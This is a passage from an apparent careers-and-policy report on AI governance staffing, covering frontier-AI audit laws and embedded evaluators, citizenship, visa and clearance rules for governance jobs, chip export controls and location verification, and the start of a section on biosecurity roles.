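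The audit covers whether a developer complied with the law and its own framework, but it does not have to establish whether the framework would prevent a disaster. A competent and honest auditor may therefore confirm that a company followed its own rules even if those rules are undemanding. Irwin calls the requirement fairly light, though stronger than any before it.

### How 2026 changed demand

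Until 2026, evaluators mostly depended on companies inviting them in. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that its capacity for such work would depend partly on whether governments mandated access, whether companies cooperated and whether it could hire the right people. Illinois has now created a legal duty, and several companies have agreed to let evaluators in.

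California passed two laws in September 2026. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 establishes how independent organisations can assess AI systems, while AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits that AB 1405 covers. An early draft barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The final version forbids them to seek or accept a job there during the audit. The change may make it easier to recruit auditors, because they can move on to better-paid company jobs, but it also gives them a reason to please a possible employer.

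Six companies also signed President Trump's voluntary September accord, which encouraged them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, according to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

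Teams of six may be too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would inevitably leave something unreviewed. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. They may both be right, since a small team can find serious problems without being able to vouch for the whole company.

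In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) questions whether METR is independent enough, as well as large enough, to be one. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants would probably bar METR from auditing Anthropic. In a field this small, stricter independence rules would leave fewer people to hire.

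Irwin reports that too few people have the skills to staff the auditing system proposed in a Massachusetts bill. The bill, still under negotiation in November 2026, would require an annual compliance audit and a separate evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months. If it covered six developers, auditors would have about 24 assignments a year, compared with six under a law like the one in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would require audits nationally, but Irwin thinks it is unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends.

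The published figures for auditors give team sizes rather than the number of open posts. The job-board count described earlier stops in March 2026, before Illinois passed its law. Less is known about enforcement staff. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its Act. The agency must estimate that cost each year, so its first estimate may give some idea of how many people it plans to employ.

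Planners should be cautious about launching a large course for auditors. The Illinois law requires the audit firm to be competent but does not require each employee to hold a licence. A firm could hire beginners to work under an expert, but it would need the expert first. People with experience in auditing, cybersecurity or model testing are likely to be useful sooner.

### The dispute over company policy jobs

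People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether to take policy jobs at the companies building the most advanced models. Supporters point out that these companies decide which models to release and how much to tell regulators. A policy employee can argue for outside testing or better security before a decision is final. The 2023 review by 80,000 Hours adds that companies may understand the technology and its risks better than anyone else. If they are willing to support good regulation, a lobbyist on their staff could help pass it.

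Critics reply that the companies have too much money at stake to reliably support such rules. The same review acknowledges this and adds that anyone with strong ties to a company may find it hard to conclude that AI development should slow down or stop. An employee's presence might also reassure outsiders without changing what the company does. 80,000 Hours calls internal governance work "critically important" but tells readers to consider the usual concerns about working at such companies before they apply.

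A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge these jobs from outside. The company dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

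The companies also give evaluators different terms. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team much as they would with a colleague, except for a few categories such as customer data. According to thezvi, Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. He argues that this arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic.

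The Illinois General Assembly barred AI developers from retaliating against employees who report certain dangers or violations, but these protections cover only people responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A compliance officer would probably qualify and a lobbyist might not, though the state's general whistleblower law still applies.

Much of the disagreement is about whether one employee can change a company's decisions. Nobody has measured this, and the answer probably varies by company and role. Candidates can at least ask which decisions they would see in advance, whether they could talk to outside evaluators, and what they could say publicly after leaving. They can also ask former members of the team whether the company ever delayed or changed a release because of the team's advice.

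## Who is allowed to take the job: citizenship, clearance, visas and location

Many people with the skills for a governance job can't legally take it. A government might hire only its own citizens, a security check might require years of residence, and a private employer might be unable to get the candidate a visa.

### US government jobs

Most non-citizens cannot work for the US federal government because one rule limits whom agencies may hire and another limits whom they may pay.

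The hiring rule covers the competitive service, the large group of federal jobs filled through open competition. Applicants generally have to be US citizens or nationals, such as people from American Samoa, according to *Do I have to be a US citizen to apply* from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). An agency that finds no qualified citizen can sometimes hire a foreigner, but only by special appointment. OPM must approve each appointment, according to a Department of Commerce personnel bulletin (2023), which also bars non-citizens from jobs with significant authority over the department, including planning, supervision and policy formulation. The department could hire a foreign engineer to run tests but not to write policy. The bulletin's number dates it to the 2007 fiscal year, so applicants may want to check whether the details have changed.

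These limits matter for AI because they cover the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests advanced models for the federal government.

The pay rule comes from the laws that fund the government. The Library of Congress' *Citizenship Requirements for Federal Employment* lists the people agencies may pay, who include citizens, permanent residents ("green card" holders) seeking citizenship, and refugees who have formally declared that they intend to become citizens. Harvard Law School advises its foreign students that the rule does not cover unpaid volunteers or staff who work outside the continental United States, but few recent graduates can afford to volunteer. The school adds that agencies strongly prefer citizens even when the law lets them pay noncitizens.

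Congress is slightly more open than the executive branch. Green card holders can take some congressional staff jobs, although 80,000 Hours says their status makes these jobs even harder to get, and individual offices may prefer citizens. Policy jobs in both branches are usually in person, and most federal ones require living in Washington or spending a lot of time there.

Citizens have also had fewer federal openings to apply for. The Trump administration froze most civilian hiring from January to October 2025. It then told agencies to set up committees to approve new hires, with exemptions for areas such as national security and immigration enforcement. The federal workforce shrank by more than 200,000 people that year. In December 2025 OPM launched the US Tech Force, a scheme to place about 1,000 early-career technologists in agencies for two years. It gives software engineers and data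 scientists a way into government but does little for someone with a policy degree.

### US security clearance

Nobody can apply for a US security clearance on their own. *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) explains that the applicant must be a US citizen and that a government agency must sponsor them for a job that involves classified information. Many policy jobs do not involve classified information.

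The employer makes a conditional offer, and the applicant fills in a long questionnaire about their past. Investigators check the answers and may interview the applicant. An official called an adjudicator then weighs the whole record and decides whether the person is eligible. After that, the government keeps checking records for as long as the person stays in the job.

Some applicants rule themselves out unnecessarily. Walsh and colleagues stress that dual citizenship does not disqualify anyone and that the government keeps no list of forbidden countries, though ties to China or other countries can complicate a case. Past debt, therapy and old drug use do not automatically disqualify people, but current drug use generally does, including marijuana use in states where it is legal. Some agencies have additional requirements, such as a polygraph test.

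Published waiting times for clearances differ because they measure different things. According to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site, people joining defence contractors recently waited an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one. The US government's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (Performance Accountability Council, 2026) gives 60 and 40 days for roughly the same two levels, but those figures cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The adjudicator's decision alone took 126 days in the contractors' Top Secret cases.

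The intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS I&A) says its clearance process takes three to four months on average and up to a year in some cases. It makes a final job offer only when the process is complete, according to its *Security Clearance Process*. A fellowship that sends people to a defence contractor should therefore allow about eight months for Top Secret, and one that sends them to a particular agency should ask that agency how long clearance takes.

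It is unclear whether clearance waits are getting shorter. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified in February 2026 that the average wait for a first Top Secret clearance had lengthened between fiscal years 2022 and 2025 (*Personnel Vetting*, 2026). The Performance Accountability Council has since reported faster investigations, but also that pending cases rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the quarter that ended in June. That increase could slow investigations again.

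Some people can start work before the final vetting decision. The council says about 80% of workers going through vetting can do this, but that figure includes jobs that need no clearance, and only about half of agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter.

Employers can hire people who already hold a clearance much faster. Officials in the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Defense Department) take up to two days to accept someone vetted by another part of the department. If an employer needs a cleared analyst within three months, teaching AI policy to a former defence official is safer than sponsoring a new graduate.

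### Visas for American think tanks and charities

Private employers in the United States may hire anyone with permission to work, and 80,000 Hours says that many think tanks are open to non-citizens. Getting that permission can be difficult. Foreign graduates of American universities have usually been able to work for a year without a sponsor, or three years if they studied a scientific or technical subject. After that, most need an employer to sponsor them.

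The usual US work visa for graduates is the H-1B. The government limits the number available to ordinary employers and holds a lottery when applications exceed the limit. Since early 2026 the lottery has favoured better-paid jobs, which puts junior policy posts at a disadvantage. Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the limit, so a think tank that qualifies can sponsor someone at any time of year.

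In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 payment for new H-1B workers. The immigration service said the payment applied mainly to people outside the country, not to those already there lawfully and changing from another visa. Nonprofits exempt from the H-1B lottery still had to pay, and for a small charity the payment could exceed the worker's first-year salary. The order was due to lapse after twelve months unless the president extended it, so an employer should check its status before making an offer. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's immigration restrictions are making foreign nationals less willing to bring their skills to the country.

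Some people can use other visas. The O-1 is for people with an exceptional record in their field, the J-1 lets universities and some research bodies host visiting scholars, and the TN is a simpler option for Canadians and Mexicans in certain professions. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, collects material on less-used routes for scientists and engineers (IFP (2024)). None of these visas makes its holder eligible for federal jobs. A person would normally have to become a permanent resident and then a citizen first, which can take more than a decade from the start of a student visa.

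### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsors their visas, according to its *Careers* page. Applicants for other roles, including policy and operations, must meet the Civil Service nationality rules. British and Commonwealth citizens qualify, as do people with indefinite leave to remain (permanent residence) or EU settled status (created for Europeans who lived in Britain before it left the EU). A few others qualify on narrower grounds.

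Under the Commonwealth rule, an Indian or Nigerian with permission to work in Britain can apply to be a policy adviser at AISI, while an American with the same experience usually cannot. An American engineer can, however, apply for a technical post there.

British vetting depends more on residence than on citizenship. Nearly all government staff go through a basic check of identity, criminal record and right to work. More sensitive jobs may need one of three further levels:

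| Level | Typical UK residence AISI expects |
|---|---|
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | At least 2 recent years |
| Security Check (SC) | At least 2 recent years |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | At least 10 years |

Not every AISI job requires these checks, but residence can still affect an applicant's chances. *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for the institute's cyber and autonomous systems team, requires only the basic check and allows people of any nationality to be considered. It also states a strong preference for people who could get CTC clearance, so an eligible applicant moving from abroad may lose the job to an equally good candidate who has lived in the UK for three years.

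Developed Vetting excludes many more people. For one job that required it, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, asked applicants to state their current nationality and their nationality at birth, and to confirm that they had lived in Britain for ten years.

Most AISI staff work in London, but the institute also offers desks in government offices in Birmingham, Bristol, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh and Salford. Staff can work partly from home and occasionally from abroad. People settled elsewhere in Britain can therefore join AISI more easily than someone in Ohio can join an agency in Washington.

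British think tanks and charities can sponsor a Skilled Worker visa if they hold a government licence. In July 2025 the government raised the usual minimum salary for this visa to £41,700, with lower minimums for some recent graduates. A junior research assistant at a small charity may earn less than the usual minimum. Foreign students who finish a British degree can work for two years without a sponsor on a Graduate visa. Those who apply from January 2027 will get eighteen months, or three years if they have a doctorate.

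Short programmes can use temporary work visas. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* offered three-month visas of this kind, a £12,000 stipend and help with travel to London. Fellows had to attend in person and full time. Those who needed a visa also had to stay for a while in the country where they applied, which could be hard for someone working or studying in a third country.

### The European Union

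Unlike AISI, the EU AI Office requires EU citizenship for engineers as well as lawyers. The European Commission's staff rules allow exceptions, but a programme cannot rely on them. Applicants also need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second, so an Irish engineer who speaks only English would have to learn another language before applying.

Contract types differ in how people get them and how long they last:

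- Permanent officials usually enter through a general competition, which can take a year or more and often tests for many jobs at once.
- Temporary agents fill posts for a fixed period, often because they have specialist knowledge.
- Contract agents also have fixed terms, which in the Commission's own departments normally add up to no more than six years. The AI Office has recruited technology specialists this way.
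- Seconded national experts stay on the payroll of another employer, usually a national ministry, while they work at the Commission.

A contract agent can start sooner than someone who waits for a competition, but has to plan for the contract's end. Secondment suits people who already work for a member state. Someone in a Polish or Dutch digital ministry might spend two years at the AI Office and then take that experience home, where national regulators also have to enforce the EU's AI Act.

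Staff with access to more sensitive EU documents need a security clearance. Their own national government investigates them and grants the clearance, so waiting times vary between member states.

The work is mostly in Brussels. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says the same of EU governance work in general, and lists location, citizenship and clearance among the factors that significantly narrow the field's candidate pools. Think tanks and advocacy groups in Brussels can hire people from outside the EU, but must obtain a Belgian work and residence permit for them. The Commission's five-month paid traineeships also admit a limited number of non-EU citizens, who may learn a lot about the institution but cannot normally go on to a staff job there.

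### People in other countries

A reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that people who discuss "talent" usually mean those in the United States and Europe, especially Britain, where most fellowships and jobs are. The reader added that the few programmes open to everyone are for technical people. Nobody replied directly to the comment.

AISI's rules support the second part of the complaint, since the institute recruits technical staff almost worldwide but not policy staff. GovAI is a counterexample, because its fellowship covers policy research, has no strict degree requirement and sponsors visas. But fellows must still meet the eligibility rules for whatever job comes next. Former fellows have gone on to the American, British and EU governments, among other employers. A fellow from Brazil could do equally good research in London and still find most of those government posts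 closed to her.

Some jobs can be done remotely. A researcher can write a policy paper from Nairobi, and a charity can employ an editor, accountant or course organiser in another country if it has a lawful way to pay them. Committee aides and lobbyists find remote work harder because their jobs depend so much on meeting people in person. GovAI sometimes relaxes its usual conditions for senior candidates, so an experienced official who cannot spend three months in London could ask for an exception.

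People can also work on AI policy where they already have citizenship. Several governments outside the United States and Europe have created institutions that need some of the same skills:

- **Canada** launched an AI safety institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. When it recruits from the public, the federal public service gives preference to veterans, citizens and permanent residents.
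- **Singapore** placed its AI safety institute at Nanyang Technological University. Universities generally find it easier than ministries to hire foreign researchers.
- **India** announced a safety institute in January 2025, organised as a network of universities and other research bodies instead of a single large office.
- **Brazil's** Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024 that gave the national data protection authority a coordinating role. Brazilian lawyers could work on the bill or on the rules needed to carry it out.

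These institutions are good places to ask about jobs, though they may not have vacancies. Someone in Delhi may still have a better chance of influencing Indian policy than of getting through a decade of American immigration procedures. A programme for such people would need mentors who know the Indian government, and a course focused on Congress would be of limited use.

### Three equally skilled candidates

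Suppose three people have the same technical, legal and policy skills. Emily is a US citizen living in Washington. Arjun is an Indian national who came to London last year for a master's degree. Zofia is a Polish lawyer in Warsaw. Emily and Zofia have never lived in Britain, and none of the three has a second nationality or permanent residence abroad. All three are considering the same six jobs.

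| Job | Emily (US) | Arjun (India) | Zofia (Poland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy post at NIST | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Researcher at a Washington think tank | Open | Needs a visa | Needs a visa |
| Technical researcher at AISI, basic check only | Needs a visa | Needs a visa | Needs a visa |
| Policy adviser at AISI | Closed | Needs a visa | Closed |
| Contract agent at the EU AI Office | Closed | Closed | Open |
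| GovAI fellowship in London | Needs a visa | Needs a visa | Needs a visa |

Of the 18 combinations of person and job, the rules bar six, nine depend on a visa, and three don't require one.

Each of the three government policy jobs has only one eligible candidate, a different person for each job. Arjun can apply to be a policy adviser at AISI because India is in the Commonwealth. After his degree, he could take the job on a Graduate visa without sponsorship from AISI. AISI would reject Emily and Zofia, whatever their experience, unless they met one of the narrower criteria.

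Some visas are also easier to arrange than others. AISI and GovAI routinely sponsor visas, so applicants there mainly face paperwork and delay. A Washington think tank might have to pay $100,000 to bring Arjun or Zofia from Europe on an H-1B, if the payment still applies. If Arjun had studied in Boston instead of London, he could probably have started work on his student status and avoided the payment when he changed visas. He would still face a long wait for a green card, because the United States limits how many each country's citizens can receive per year and demand from India is very high.

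Vetting can reduce the numbers further. If AISI's technical job required a Security Check, none of the three would normally have lived in Britain long enough. Arjun could reach two years of residence during his Graduate visa, but Emily and Zofia would first have to move to Britain and do something else while they built up the time. If the job required Developed Vetting, all three would be about a decade away from qualifying.

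A programme that trained all three for Washington would have one graduate ready to work there and two who needed an employer willing to sponsor them. It could place all three if it also had contacts in London and Brussels. Either way, it would need to ask applicants about every nationality they hold, their current visa and when it expires, where they have lived for the past ten years, and where they are willing to move. It should use the answers to decide which jobs to prepare each person for. If it rejected Arjun because he cannot work at NIST, it would lose the only one of the three who could become a policy adviser at AISI.

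## Hardware roles: bringing chip expertise into policy

### Why chips give governments a point of control

AI developers need algorithms, data and computing power. Governments can control chips more easily than algorithms and data, because chips are physical and countable, while the other two are files that people can copy and send anywhere. According to 80,000 Hours, developers cannot in practice train the most advanced models on general-purpose processors, and those stuck with older AI chips spend more time and money on training. Developers also have to put thousands of chips in the same facility so that the chips can exchange data quickly. Such a facility uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide.

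Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC produce them. These manufacturers rely on machines from the Dutch company ASML that cost about $150 million each. A government with influence over one of these companies can affect the global supply of chips.

This leverage may not last. As algorithms become more efficient, developers need fewer chips to reach the same capability, and some dangerous models may eventually need only hardware that is too common to track. In 2023, 80,000 Hours thought access to affordable computing power would very likely remain vital until at least 2028, and probably longer. That date matters to a student about to start a four-year engineering degree.

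### What hardware specialists do

Some specialists forecast how much computing power AI developers will have and what it will cost. Small misunderstandings about the industry can distort these forecasts. A hardware researcher, commenting on a graduate student's post titled *What does it mean to become an expert in AI Hardware?* (2021), pointed out that a leading forecast relied on the sale price of chips. That price leaves out electricity, networking and the data centre. It also includes the seller's profit, which a company like Google does not pay on chips it designs for itself.

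Other specialists advise on export controls. In 2022, Nvidia adjusted a chip to stay under a technical limit, and an engineer can warn officials which specifications a company could easily change to do the same. Specialists also design ways to verify how companies use chips, and build prototypes of the security features that verification would need.

### Can a chip reliably report its location?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. US authorities believe billions of dollars' worth have reached Chinese buyers anyway through intermediaries, many of them in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. If chips could report their location, investigators would know which shipments to look into. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) describes how this might work.

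The main method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature and the time the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds and the chip spends *p* of them computing its answer, the chip is at most *c*(*t* − *p*)/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. For example, if a server in Singapore gets a reply after 5 milliseconds and the chip spent 1 millisecond computing it, the chip is at most 600 km away. It cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how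 measurements from several servers can narrow down the chip's location.

Location verification policy needs people who know whether existing chips can support it. A former Intel firmware engineer told AI Frontiers that it probably wouldn't be much work for Nvidia, because the chips already have the hardware they need to communicate and Nvidia would only have to update the firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip (*Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites an estimate of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. It also reports a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100 chip. But according to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says the signed self-reporting used by its own tracking tool works only on its two newest generations of chips (*NVIDIA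 Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). An engineer would have to work out which older chips a law could realistically cover.

**Cryptography.** The signature has to prove which chip answered. Otherwise, a smuggler could ship the chip to China and leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to reply in its place. The number must also be unpredictable, or the smuggler could record the chip's answers before shipping it.

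**Hardware security.** Someone with physical access to a chip and the right laboratory equipment can defeat a sound cryptographic protocol. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that Nvidia did not design its protections to resist advanced physical attacks. An attacker might extract the secret key with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope, then copy it to another computer, for example one in Singapore.

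Tee and Happel therefore tried to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish varies from chip to chip. They tested it on 24 Nvidia H200 chips. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time. They have not yet shown that the method works on thousands of chips, or that a chip's fingerprint stays the same as it ages or changes temperature.

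Timing is another problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so an attacker who made the program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel through optical fibre to a city 2,900 km away and back. The chip could then be in China while appearing to be in Singapore. Tee and Happel recognise this risk and say that proprietary knowledge of how the chips work would greatly help in testing for such speed-ups.

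**Supply chains.** Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders, distributors and a large network of resellers. A smuggler can divert chips before anyone switches them on, when they can't yet answer messages. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, allegedly in part by showing inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers. Someone who knows how companies ship and install servers would think to ask for one to be switched on.

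**Trade law.** US export law applies to foreign resellers, but Nvidia and the server builders are generally not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew the reseller meant to divert the chips. Avellar and Grunewald explain that these companies cannot escape liability by deliberately ignoring warning signs. If a chip stops responding, it may be in China, or it may be broken or unplugged, so a lawyer has to decide what the owner must then prove. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that one version of a US bill allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but this point is easy to check against the bill's text.

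For now, a chip that is switched on and connected can show roughly where it is, but a determined owner with a good laboratory may be able to fake the location. Voltgrid News relays an estimate that the best accuracy is about 20 miles, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not one data centre from its neighbour. The method also cannot show who is using the chip, so it would not reveal a Chinese company renting it over the internet. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining location checks with a small number of physical inspections.

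### Why one expert is not enough

A policy analyst without technical knowledge could only have guessed whom to believe in the argument over this technology. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replied that working prototypes existed and that chips already send out data on their temperature and power use.

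Congressman Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, was better prepared. He is a former physicist who designed several computer chips, according to Reuters. In an interview relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, during technical discussions, that they could of course track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. But on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its tracking tool.

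A chip designer working alone could make the opposite mistake. Even if the firmware update is as easy as the former Intel engineer thinks, a smuggler may still be able to extract the key, divert the crate or rent out the chip. Estimates of the time needed also vary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that tracking of this kind would take two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald include it among methods that could be ready in about one year. An organisation working on the question needs at least a hardware security specialist, an export lawyer, and someone who understands enough of both subjects to notice when the other two have made incompatible assumptions.

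### The size of the field and present demand

The only published count of these specialists appears to be from mid-2023, when the 80,000 Hours hardware review estimated that 3 to 12 full-time equivalents were forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware, and 10 to 20 were working on other compute governance projects. Erich Grunewald made the tally informally and raised the upper figures to allow for anyone he had missed. He left out support staff and included only people motivated by existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. A chip engineer advising the US government for ordinary national security reasons would not have counted. The 2025 count of the whole field did not separate hardware specialists from other staff.

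Demand has probably grown since then, because Congress is close to requiring the technology. In early December 2026, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one. The March version of the act gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. If the final law keeps that deadline, the department will need technical advice throughout 2027.

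Former officials estimated that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, lost up to 50 skilled employees over 18 months, including semiconductor experts, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). RedState is a partisan conservative site, but it took this estimate from CBS News. It also reports that BIS has fewer than 200 special agents.

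BIS has asked Congress to raise its budget from $235 million to $450 million. The staff it wants include 38 specialised engineers and 290 enforcement agents (Easterling, 2026, *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*). The engineers would help decide licence applications and give technical evidence, including as expert witnesses in criminal trials (Mondaq, *More Guards, No Guides*). The head of BIS told Congress in July that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle (Mondaq, *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*). Congress was still considering the request in late November, so it is too early to plan a course around the 38 engineering posts. Most of those posts would also be closed to foreign engineers.

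Two smaller bills could add to the work. One, which the Senate passed in May, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). BIS would then need staff who could quickly judge technical claims. The other would create technical advisory committees at BIS, which might let engineers advise the government without leaving their jobs (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*).

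Companies are also hiring. Nvidia is looking for a chief compliance officer and creating a team to assess the national security risks of its products and customers. In August 2026, Lucid Computing in San Francisco advertised for a hardware engineer to design secure ways of verifying AI computation. The job description on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* was AI-generated, so applicants should check the details with the company.

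For work in Washington, 80,000 Hours suggests the think tanks RAND, CSET, the Center for a New American Security and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Researchers also do this work on fellowships. Wayne Tee did his fingerprinting research on a Pivotal Research Fellowship, and Bruna Avellar did part of her work on export verification as a fellow at IAPS. These examples show where an engineer might apply, but give little idea of how many places there are.

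### Moving an engineer into policy or teaching a policy analyst hardware

An experienced engineer can become useful in policy much sooner than a policy analyst can become a hardware expert, because the knowledge that 80,000 Hours considers scarcest takes years to acquire. Someone who began a four-year computer engineering degree in 2027 and then worked at a chip company for three years would be ready in 2034. An engineer who already has that experience could take a one-year policy fellowship and be ready in 2028. Even 2028 may be too late to help write the first chip-security rules, so BIS may need to hire engineers directly or borrow them.

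Engineers still have to learn how agencies make decisions and how to explain a technical problem to a lawyer. 80,000 Hours suggests policy fellowships or research assistant posts, and says some engineers can move straight into a senior role, especially if they already know something about AI governance. A master's degree in public policy is another option. The 2021 post quotes Danny Hernandez, then a researcher at OpenAI, who thought someone with this degree and a hardware background would quickly become one of the best-qualified people in the field.

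Pay is the main obstacle. US law caps most civil servants' salaries at a little under $200,000, and senior engineers at leading chip companies can earn far more than that, including shares. Engineers who plan to move into policy later can save more than usual while in industry, so that they don't come to depend on the higher income. A programme could help by paying fellows more than a typical policy stipend, though it could then afford fewer of them.

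An engineer's knowledge may also be narrow. The hardware researcher who commented on the 2021 post said that most experts they spoke to knew one specific, near-term subject and had little time to talk. Someone who has spent ten years designing memory may know little about extracting keys. A confidentiality agreement may prevent a former employee from sharing the details policymakers need.

Training a policy analyst makes sense when the job is to coordinate specialists or draft rules. In a few months, the analyst could learn what firmware is, why a chip's reply time limits how far away it can be, and which questions to ask an engineer. That wouldn't be enough to judge whether Tee and Happel's fingerprints are secure, but it would help a congressional aide notice that "technically feasible" doesn't mean "hard to cheat".

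Some engineers can help without changing jobs by advising governance researchers part-time, which 80,000 Hours recommends. It thinks that even one person who understands a neglected aspect of hardware could add a lot. It is less sure whether the field needs many more experts or only a few. A programme might therefore start by asking think tanks and agencies which technical questions they cannot answer, then look for engineers who have worked on those questions.

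### Objections to the work

Export controls can raise tensions, and China may well see them as an attempt to hold it back. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the same verification methods could later help countries monitor an international agreement on AI. Both sides would have to trust the measurements for that to work, but in their proposal chip makers such as Nvidia set up the landmark servers, and a Chinese official would have little reason to accept an American company's results.

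Limiting access to chips could also concentrate power. Regulators can reduce this risk by applying rules only to very large clusters, so that universities and small companies can carry on as before. But the few companies and governments allowed to own the largest clusters would still gain an advantage. 80,000 Hours lists concentration of power among the ways the work could do more harm than good, and advises hardware specialists to think through their plans with experts in strategy and policy.

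Others worry about surveillance. Supporters can reply that a location check doesn't reveal what a chip is computing. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft Chip Security Act excluded consumer hardware and banned features that could disable a chip without due process. It also postponed more intrusive measures until after a study. Still, it is reasonable to fear that tracking could lead to control. The 2024 IAPS proposal suggested that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips remotely, and Foster originally wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting. How much privacy people keep will depend on what later laws allow, so privacy lawyers can also contribute.

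Finally, engineers who join chip companies to gain experience may help build faster chips, and so speed up the AI progress they are worried about. One junior engineer probably makes little difference at a company with tens of thousands of staff, but a brilliant designer might make more. 80,000 Hours values industry jobs mainly for the skills and contacts they provide, so the concern is greatest for people who plan to leave but then stay for the salary. Recruiting engineers who already have the experience raises the least concern, since moving them into policy takes them away from making faster chips.

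## Biosecurity roles: who is needed as AI changes biological risk

Chip rules can slow the spread of dangerous AI models, but they do little about models that people already have. Some AI safety programmes therefore also train people to prevent biological attacks or limit the damage from them. MATS, for example, opened a biosecurity track in autumn 2026. It said that chatbots were becoming more helpful with laboratory work, and that AI tools for biological design were causing dangers to arrive sooner that existing defences were not built for. It wants projects that could make a difference within 6 to 12 months.

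### How AI developers have responded

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all increased their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. One common safeguard is a classifier, a program that detects dangerous requests so the company can block them.

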